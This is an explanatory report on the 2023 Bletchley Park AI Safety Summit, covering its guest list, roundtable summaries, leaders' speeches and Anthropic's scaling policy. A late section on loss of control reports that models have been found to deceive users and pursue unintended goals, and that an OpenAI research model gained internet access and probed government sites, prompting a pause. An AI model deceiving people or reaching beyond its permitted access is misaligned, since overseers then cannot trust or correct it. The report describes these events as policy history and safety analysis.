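# The Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of November 2023: proceedings, attendance and chair's statements

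## What was the summit, and who attended on each day?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted and chaired it at Bletchley Park, an estate in Milton Keynes, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended, and on the first day 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text, the Bletchley Declaration. The summit was the first of its kind, and governments have since held others in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Most sessions were private, so outsiders know about them largely from official summaries, speeches and the notes of a few journalists.

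### Why Sunak called it

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. Accounts differ on whether he met President Biden at the White House that day or the next. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited a warning issued a week earlier by dozens of experts that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Sunak had met the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street that May. National ambition was also a motive. Officials ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and argued that leaving the EU let it move faster. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) also reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European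 particle physics laboratory.

Neither idea appears in the five objectives that the UK government published on 4 September:

1. a common understanding of frontier AI's risks and of why they call for action;
2. a process for continuing to work together internationally;
3. safety measures for individual organisations to take;
4. joint research, including on how to evaluate what models can do, and new standards;
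5. a showcase of the good that safely developed AI could do around the world.

A summit could meet all five objectives without any country changing a law, which suited Sunak. Six days before the opening, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that Britain would not "rush to regulate" something nobody yet fully understood. He worried that only the companies were testing their own models, when only governments could properly judge the risks to national security. He wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He chose Bletchley Park because Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers cracked the Enigma cipher there, and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it the most fitting place to meet.

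The summit covered "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In the autumn of 2023 this included the models behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though a model stops meeting the definition once better ones appear. The scope also included narrow systems, built for a single task, if their capabilities were dangerous enough. Officials chose to focus on two risks: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy, and much of the later argument over the guest list stems from that choice.

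The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. It singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, which may differ from one country to the next. They also resolve to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism and sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

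### A broad day and a small one

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists Wednesday 1 November as a day for all participants, with an opening plenary, eight roundtables on risks and responses, and a panel on AI in education. On Thursday, Sunak was to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was to meet her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. The second day's split into two meetings matters for understanding China's attendance.

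The schedule of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, shows that Sunak's part of Thursday was further divided. She had one session with only foreign leaders, and another an hour later that also included business executives and civil society.

### The guest list

On the eve of the summit, the UK government published a list of the organisations it expected, without naming the people they would send. The list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host.

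| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya, Ukraine |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent, techUK |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Council of Europe |

The "Academia and civil society" category covers a wide range of organisations. At least 17 of its 46 entries are universities or parts of them, including three from Oxford. The rest include learned societies, a grant-maker (Open Philanthropy), a British state research agency, groups that work on catastrophic risk (such as the Alignment Research Center) and groups that work on present harms (such as the Algorithmic Justice League), but no trade unions.

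UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* reports that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had American headquarters. Thirty-four of the 40 were technology companies, and 18 of those were large, established firms. From China, the attendee list includes the government, Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety.

Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, credited the organisers with including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey. They judged the Global South's presence outside governments "middling at best". They blamed the process, because non-governmental guests learned of their places a month or less beforehand, while a British visa took three weeks on average. The attendance list supports their judgement of attendance. Among its 46 academic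 and civil society entries, Africa is represented by the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and Latin America by the National University of Cordoba.

With Britain added, the attendance list comes to 28 countries, the same total as the Declaration's, but the countries are not all the same. The attendance list includes New Zealand, which was not an original signatory, and omits Chile, which signed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), written after the event, also lists New Zealand among the main participants and omits Chile. New Zealand therefore very probably attended without joining the Declaration, which it later joined on 23 October 2024. Chile's attendance is less clear. The Declaration includes it among the "countries represented", so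 the British government counted it as present, but neither list of participants includes it.

The head counts differ as well. Officials had planned for about 100 people. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave the same figure in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, citing the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. Reuters also reported "around 100" on 2 November, in *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150 representatives over the two days. The higher figure fits the list better. One delegate from each organisation would make 120 before counting the hosts, and some sent several. The United States, for example, sent both its commerce secretary and its vice-president. "Around 100" may describe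 the plan, or the number in the building at one time.

### Who was there on each day

Wednesday was mostly a day for ministers. Donelan presided, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, attended both days, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023). Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year, also attended on Wednesday, and two people told Reuters what he had said to other attendees.

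For Thursday the best witness is a pool reporter, a journalist who takes notes on behalf of the whole press corps. Erica Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, watched Harris arrive last of the leaders, just before noon, and line up with 22 others for the group photograph. Green identified these leaders, all there in person:

- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission
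- Giorgia Meloni, prime minister of Italy
- António Guterres, secretary-general of the United Nations
- Robert Habeck, vice-chancellor of Germany
- Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia

Among the company representatives, she identified Sam Altman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta, James Manyika of Google and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI. A news agency caption in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) adds Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister. With Sunak and Harris, that makes 12 of the 23 people in the picture.

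The leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined by video. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, took part from his office in Tokyo, while a more junior minister, Takuo Komori, travelled to Bletchley (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The evidence for other company heads is patchier. Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all attended sessions on Thursday, but did not say whom they sent. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the tech leaders who came, but does not give a day. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection, also attended, though Green does not name him among the people in the photograph. The UK government's closing release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes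 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which on its own makes his attendance likely but does not confirm it.

Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, did not attend. Neither did the German chancellor, according to Taylor Wessing's *The AI Safety Summit*. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023) reported that Downing Street denied world leaders were snubbing the event, and added that the conflict in the Middle East had taken up their attention since the summer. Even so, Meloni was the only head of government from the rest of the G7 whom Green or the caption placed at Bletchley in person. The US, France and Germany sent deputies or ministers.

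### China: invited, then out of sight

Liz Truss, Sunak's immediate predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing would not keep to anything it agreed, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Other Conservative critics doubted that a rival and possible military threat belonged in talks about sensitive technology.

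Some experts had argued before the summit that China should be invited. In a discussion summarised in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), several participants said the chance to include China might not last. They thought China would probably be excluded from talks at the OECD and the G7, and would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had drafted without it. One participant disagreed. Sunak said at the Royal Society that any serious strategy had to include "at least trying to engage" every leading AI power.

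Wu signed the Declaration on Wednesday, which gave Sunak a result to point to. On Thursday Wu was missing from the handshakes and the photograph, and Reuters reported that China was not present. Reuters revised this the next day in a story that Kontan ran as *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, which reported the Chinese science ministry's statement that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries. The closest to an official reason came from Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, who had told Bloomberg TV on Wednesday that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China. Reuters suggested two other possible reasons: Wu was junior to the others on Thursday, and China did not back that day's statement on safety testing. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded,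 he did not answer directly. He said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong".

Wu seems more likely to have attended Donelan's parallel session than the closed meetings of government leaders, where Hall and Ray place him. Donelan's session was for her counterparts, and a vice-minister of science is roughly that, while the British government described Sunak's own meeting as one of like-minded representatives. If so, China was at Bletchley on both days and missed only the session where governments and companies agreed on testing.

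### Workers, civil society and regulators

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023) wrote in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories objected to "a closed door event" focused on remote dangers from systems built by the companies now seeking to shape the rules. They were concerned about harms already happening, such as firing by algorithm, profiling by postcode in loan assessments, and predictive policing. Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed, and Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists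 as signatories.

The government had wanted a small meeting. To involve everyone else, it had already partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute on four events in October, whose results were to feed into the planning. On the day of the letter, Donelan (2023) praised a wider series of public events in London and other cities in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders. The letter, however, had asked for an "equal seat at the table" rather than consultation.

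Some of the critics were on the guest list, including the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had both backed the letter. Twelve attending organisations and individuals then issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reproduces. The signatories wrote that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of civil society and that they themselves could not speak for the communities AI affects. They also wanted binding regulation, starting with enforcement of existing laws. Harris told reporters on Thursday that the United States had helped civil society get a seat. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described Amba Kak of AI Now as one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". Dozens of such groups were on the full list, so this presumably refers to Thursday's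 session, where at least six companies had places.

Executives of medium-sized listed technology companies also complained, telling Axios that they could not get in because invitations went to firms with the largest models. Clifford replied that the organisers wanted to scrutinise the builders of potentially dangerous systems and did not want to "pull up the drawbridge". But the list also included organisations that did not fit that rule, such as the defence start-up Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the trade body techUK. Given these exceptions, the limit on numbers does not explain why the organisers included no unions.

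Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown write in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that regulators were also missing. Britain's data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators instead took part in one of the outside events through their joint forum. Under the government's own policy, these regulators would oversee AI in their sectors.

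## What was said on the first day, in the plenary and the eight roundtables?

Reporters heard Wednesday's opening speeches but not the eight roundtables that followed. That same day, the British government published a page or less of bullet points on each roundtable.

### The opening plenary

Donelan, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment" and acknowledged that her guests disagreed. She said that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She wanted the day to move the argument from speculation towards evidence, so researchers from the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British team soon to become the AI Safety Institute, began each morning session with a demonstration. Donelan also announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and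 France another in a year.

Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, announced an American AI Safety Institute within NIST, her department's standards body. The institute would help develop standards, provide places to test models, and run a consortium with universities, companies and non-profits. She also committed it to a formal partnership with its British counterpart. The two governments signed one in 2024, and Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, called the signing the culmination of her promise at Bletchley.

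Wu Zhaohui agreed with his hosts about safety but differed from some of them about access. He called AI technology "uncertain, unexplainable", according to Newsday (2023), and RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him asking for a risk-based testing system and for AI to remain always under human control. According to the official translation reported by Coulter, Sandle and James, he also told the plenary that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and he said the technology should be available to the public on open-source terms. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall and Gordon in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) that he took the remark about rights as an allusion to American limits on chip exports. His reading is plausible because Washington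 had tightened those limits two weeks earlier.

DatacenterDynamics reported that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called the choice between present and future risks "a false debate" because rules for today's risks would also help with the more uncertain ones. She asked for "smart regulations combined with voluntary commitments". King Charles, in a video recorded before he left for Kenya, compared AI to electricity and the harnessing of fire. *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'* (Elston, 2023) quotes his call to address AI's risks as countries had addressed climate change, with "urgency, unity and collective strength".

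Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, cautioned delegates about what the roundtables could achieve. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that beliefs in the room varied widely and that nobody knew for sure whether the next jumps in computing power would bring new capabilities or harms.

### Four roundtables on risk

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries of all eight roundtables. Officials described the points as "discussed with the Chairs", and the government published them as host of the summit, not as British policy. The summaries name no participants except the chair and do not record how many people agreed with a point.

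François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian minister, led the session on misuse. According to its summary, GPT-4 and equivalent systems made it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks, including cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Models were "very likely" to become more capable and more accessible to such people, so the risk would grow. The summary also describes the risks to the public as "significant" and includes a call for "global and decisive action now". If the existing models helped attackers only slightly, participants must have based that urgency mostly on how they expected the technology to develop.

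Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable leaps in capability, in which larger models gain abilities that nobody planned. Participants thought it "very likely we will continue to be surprised". They also noted that people can connect a model of any size to other systems, in too many combinations for a developer to anticipate the results before release. The group wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions and did not accept the promise of benefits as a reason to "skip or rush" it.

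Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, led the session on loss of control, whose summary is the most hedged of the eight. According to the summary, AI systems at the time were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had little ability to act in the real world. Future models would probably improve in all these respects. Current models posed no existential risk, and it was "unclear whether we could ever develop systems" that would substantially escape human control. But there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future system could threaten humanity's existence if it were misaligned (with goals different from those its developers intended), misused or badly controlled.

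The summary then mentions a possible pause, which no other roundtable's summary does. The group thought it "may be suitable" to take stronger action in the near term, which "may include" greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". People could go on using existing AI while researchers worked on safety. This is too heavily qualified to be a recommendation, and the group added that any such measure would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round it. Still, the host government published the suggestion under its own name, having just promised not to rush into regulation.

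TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reported that Pause AI protesters outside the front gate were asking for a temporary halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection told a press conference that he disagreed with them for now. But he did not rule out a pause, and expected the industry to have to consider one "very seriously" at some point in the next five years or so.

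Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on frontier AI's effects on society. Its participants saw current systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply before looking for new tools. They also wanted evaluations to continue after a model's release and to cover real workflows, because a fixed set of test questions misses much of what happens in use.

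*On the UK Summit* reproduces an account of the day by Kanjun Qiu, an AI company founder who took part. In one demonstration, a language model invented people for a fake university, wrote everyday posts for them with misinformation mixed in, and produced code to create a thousand such profiles. Qiu also described a study of a deliberately biased writing assistant. People who had written with it tended afterwards to share the view it was biased towards, and only 34% of them noticed the bias.

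### Four roundtables on responses

The afternoon sessions dealt with who should act. Donelan chaired the session on developers, which covered responsible capability scaling. Participants had not settled how far companies should go on scaling up, or whether anyone could stop them. They agreed that companies were "making significant progress" on safety policies but had to take them further in "months, not years". Company policies were "just the baseline", and governments still needed to set standards and regulate. According to the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one of first global AI* (2023), delegates were expected to consider how to define risk thresholds, but the summary does not contain any.

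Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, led the session on national policy. Her group argued that regulation could drive innovation, for instance through product safety laws and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wanted more thought about what the new safety institutes would do. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety* (2023), Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute read the eight summaries, especially Finlay's, as a case for British legislation that Sunak considered premature.

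Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, chaired the session on the international community. His group expected the number of countries hosting frontier systems to rise rapidly. It set three priorities for the next twelve months: a shared understanding of capabilities and risks, coordinated safety research and evaluation, and partnerships that reduce global inequalities. It left these to existing international forums and proposed no new body.

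The scientists, led by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, were blunter. Their summary begins, "Current models are not the answer". They wanted new designs that are safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove. Companies selling AI should have to prove it is safe, and scientists should design the tests. The group planned to list open research questions and warned against the concentration of power that the internet had brought.

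### Anthropic's policy as an example

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described to delegates how responsible capability scaling could work in practice. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he began by saying that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year. The resulting general improvement was predictable, he said, but when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill was not. He compared this to a new model of car that had some chance of sprouting a rocket booster.

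Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, committed the company to testing its models at regular intervals as it scaled them up. If a test revealed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release that model or train a stronger one until the specified safeguards were in place. The policy grouped models into AI safety levels (ASL), based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous biological material.

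| Level | What places a model there | What Amodei said it required |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Little or no risk, as with a chess program | No measures described |
| ASL-2 | Some present-day risks, but no truly dangerous capabilities; Anthropic's models in 2023 | Published model documentation, outside testers, strong security |
| ASL-3 | Practical help with catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protection against theft of the model; no dangerous answers even when world experts try to extract them; a full definition of ASL-4 |
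| ASL-4 | Near-human autonomy, or the world's main source of a serious security threat | Probably a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings, to argue positively that it is safe |

Amodei admitted that meeting the ASL-3 requirement on dangerous answers would take research breakthroughs. He had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and he advised other companies to let a missed safety deadline delay training and products. He presented the policy as "a prototype" for regulation rather than a substitute, and said governments could take the best parts and build testing and auditing regimes. A year later, at a meeting in San Francisco, he went further and said that testing had to become mandatory, The Edge Singapore reported.

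Anthropic rolled back the policy's central promise, a commitment to pause training, in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company maintains its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. Anthropic had written the promise itself and so could withdraw it. Donelan's roundtable had identified this weakness when it called company policies a baseline.

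### Where the groups pulled apart

Open models caused the sharpest division. A developer who releases a model openly lets anyone download, study and modify it, and cannot take it back. Yi Zeng's group saw benefits for research and transparency but expressed "particular concern" about misuse. The session, led by a Chinese scientist, thus published a more cautious position than the Chinese minister had taken that morning. McLean's group wanted to discuss the matter "but not too heatedly", which suggests that some of the discussion had been heated.

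Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that "a few puritans" preached open-source orthodoxy, but granted that open models could keep economic power from concentrating in a handful of companies. As Qiu understood the dispute, one side held that current models were safe and that people should be free to study them, while the other feared giving bad actors a head start. She thought both might accept arrangements that let people study the models without giving bad actors access. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told TIME that the summit had too many topics to go into much detail.

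The groups also meant different things by "existential". Teo's group used it for threats to human survival and found no such risk in current models, while Schaake's used it for threats to democracy and rights, which it found existing AI already posed. These findings are compatible, but the groups had different priorities, as Teo's was preparing for future systems and Schaake's wanted existing rules applied to present ones. In London that day, Harris made much the same point as Schaake's group. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had earlier called for a pause, thought the quarrel was "starting to melt away", because people worried about extinction needed allies among those warning of immediate harms (DigiTimes). Ciaran Martin, another of the Oxford academics, still found the tension "very much in evidence at Bletchley".

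Donelan's published summary is milder on company policies than at least one minister's account. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies' presentations were like "school kids marking their own homework". She said companies wanted more time to test before regulation arrived, but also wanted their products on the market because only ordinary users could test them properly. The day convinced her of the need to regulate "as fast as we can". Donelan also called for regulation in her summary, but its only assessment of the companies' work so far was "significant progress".

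### How well the bullet points reflect the rooms

The chairs stood by their main points in public. In a livestream at the end of the day, McLean repeated the call for "epistemic modesty" and said she had left inclusion until last "because it's the most important". Donelan reported consensus that trusted outside organisations should run benchmarks. Cuéllar warned against AI becoming "a province in the Global North", which was stronger wording than anything in his group's published points. Officials are therefore unlikely to have invented or badly distorted what the chairs heard.

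Participants' recollections also match several of the points. Qiu remembered researchers objecting that evaluations were static and ignored workflows, an objection that also appears in Schaake's summary. Poppy Gustafsson, the head of Darktrace, attended the session on loss of control, and Landi (2023), in *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss*, quotes what she remembered from it: "We are giving AI control". Teo's summary includes that idea in a line about decisions people should not hand over. But three of its six points concern existential risk and how to restrict or pause development, and neither woman mentions a pause. Perhaps only a few people in the room raised it.

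The summaries barely mention the "significant disagreements" between countries of the north and south that Suleyman described to reporters. They also omit forecasts of when AI might reason or become hard to control. Von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety*, said on Thursday that delegates had "very much discussed" how soon machines might reason, with some expecting it within five years. Cuéllar recalled a well-regarded industry delegate who thought that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 could behave in ways that people would struggle to control.

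Personal accounts also have faults. Cuéllar wrote that China had joined a commitment to test models before release, which it had not. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, found most of the important decisions "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". A bullet point is good evidence that somebody raised an idea and the chair let it stand, but not that most of the room agreed.

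### The judgement on control, three years later

Teo's group was describing the models of 2023, and few participants seem to have looked far beyond them. Qiu recalled "almost no discussion around agents", meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human prompting. She thought this was because agents were mediocre at the time.

That part of the 2023 description is no longer accurate. Agents are now widely used and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By February 2025, Anthropic was reporting significant evidence that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways unless developers train them very carefully. In August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work, Sam Altman said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

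OpenAI paused again the next month, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the behaviour unexpected and the pause the company's second in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, set out how the company now contains and monitors models from training onwards.

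"Relatively easily controlled" is hard to defend as a description of such systems. But OpenAI could still halt the work and correct the problem, so the episode was not a loss of control in the summit's sense. Teo's group also correctly expected models to get better at planning and acting. The group left open whether a future system could threaten human survival, and that question is no closer to being settled.

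A pause was the most tentative idea of the day, but one happened in less than three years, sooner than Suleyman's five. Teo's group had described a pause in which governments would supply incentives and check compliance. Instead, OpenAI halted its own work for days or weeks at a time while its competitors carried on. After the August pause, Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but not stopping, and that the leading companies now preferred to speak of "pacing".

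## What happened on the second day, from the leaders' sessions to the Musk conversation?

Reporters saw less of the summit on Thursday 2 November than on Wednesday. Sunak chaired two private sessions at Bletchley Park, his ministers ran three roundtables, and in the evening he interviewed Elon Musk in London. Most of what outsiders know about the leaders' arguments comes from speeches and notes that their own offices released.

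### Sunak's two sessions

Sunak met the leaders at the door of the mansion. As Harris walked up, a reporter shouted a question about whether the summit would make a difference. She said it would, then ignored a second question about whether AI would "exterminate us". The group photograph followed about 15 minutes later.

The first session, for leaders only, was due to begin at 12:30. Only one member of the press pool could go in for the opening, and Green described the scene with help from a CNN crew. Harris walked in talking to von der Leyen and sat on Sunak's right at a round table with about half a dozen other leaders. Sunak praised American work on AI and thanked Kishida and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who had joined by video. Harris did not speak before the reporter had to leave. Company executives and civil society groups joined the second session, which no journalists saw.

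A White House official told the press pool that Harris planned to urge the companies there to put the wellbeing of customers, the security of communities and the stability of democracies ahead of profit. That evening, Sunak told Musk that there had been "a good debate today about open source", presumably referring to the session with the companies.

The war in Gaza took up much of the time between sessions. Harris and Guterres discussed it for about 20 minutes, mainly how to get aid in. When Harris spoke to reporters before leaving, they asked her more questions about Israel and Gaza than about AI.

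### What the leaders argued for

Ursula von der Leyen made the most detailed proposal. She drew one lesson each from nuclear physics, aviation and cybersecurity: scientists must be independent, operators must publish and follow up their errors, and organisations that share warnings stop attacks from spreading. For the second session she turned these into four "pillars":

1. independent scientists with public funding and access to the best supercomputers;
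2. internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety;
3. routine reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause;
4. an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers", meaning recognised experts whose warnings take priority.

Two of the four deal with what happens after something goes wrong. Von der Leyen reasoned that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers have to act quickly when problems appear, including after release. Sunak had put most of his effort into testing before release. She also wanted binding rules, and public authorities with the power to intervene where self-regulation failed. The EU's AI Act was then in final negotiations, and she suggested that a European AI Office could enforce it for the most advanced models in all 27 member states. The Commission set up that office in 2024.

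According to her script for the second session, the leaders had discussed the four pillars in the first. But the Commission released the text "as prepared", so this is weak evidence that anyone else discussed them.

In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, António Guterres (2023) called for new solutions to AI's risks, based on existing principles in the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His first concern was that companies had released powerful models in the past year with little thought for users' safety. He also feared long-term damage to jobs, cultural diversity and democracy, and warned that geopolitical tension could grow if a few countries and companies controlled AI. He said inequality was already "a reality", citing a ranking of countries' readiness for AI in which no African country made the top 50 and 21 of the bottom 25 were African.

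Guterres counted more than 100 existing sets of ethical principles for AI. They largely agreed, for instance that people must be able to shut a system down, but there was no global oversight. The week before, he had launched an advisory body with members from every region, and he expected its first recommendations by the end of the year. He said the State of the Science Report, the scientific review Britain had proposed, could inform this body's work.

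The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November* says Guterres took part in both of Sunak's sessions. But it dates his statement only to "the occasion of the summit", so he may not have read it to the other leaders. He was still asking for global oversight three years later, when Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reported that he had urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight.

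Harris had made her main argument the day before, at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence. She also described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. In each case, she asked whether the harm was not "existential" for that person or their family. She argued that AI safety therefore had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

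She said that privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies, but she also called for new legislation. The voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from the leading companies were only "an initial step", she said, because history showed that without strong oversight some technology firms put profit first. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work on AI in the public interest.

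British officials had left bias and misinformation to other forums, so the vice-president was asking for a wider agenda than her hosts had set. Harris (2023) said bluntly in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* that part of the American role was "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum. She believed her message had had an effect, and said disinformation was among the biggest worries of most leaders she had spoken to. She had an interest in reporting success, but one of the day's roundtables supports her claim about disinformation.

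Giorgia Meloni told the summit that Italy would hold an international conference in 2024 on making AI "a complement to the workforce rather than a replacement", according to italynews.online's *Italy to host AI conference during G7 Presidency*. The Italian government does not seem to have published the speech. Its listing for the day (Italian Government, 2023) has only notices of her attendance and of a morning meeting with Sunak. Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead* reports that in a later speech to her government colleagues, she listed job losses, geopolitical rivalry and damage to democracy as risks for the G7 to address.

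The British and Italian governments stressed different parts of the morning meeting between Sunak and Meloni. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023) begins with AI and British support for Italy's plans. The Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the Middle East and migration, and mentions AI only in the last sentence.

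### Three roundtables led by British ministers

The UK government published summaries of the ministers' roundtables on 3 November, on the same terms as Wednesday's.

Oliver Dowden's group considered priorities for the years to 2028. Its five points mostly cover benefits, such as better public services and planning for climate emergencies, and the skills and public trust needed to achieve them. The summary mentions addressing risks so that people can enjoy the opportunities, but does not name any specific risk.

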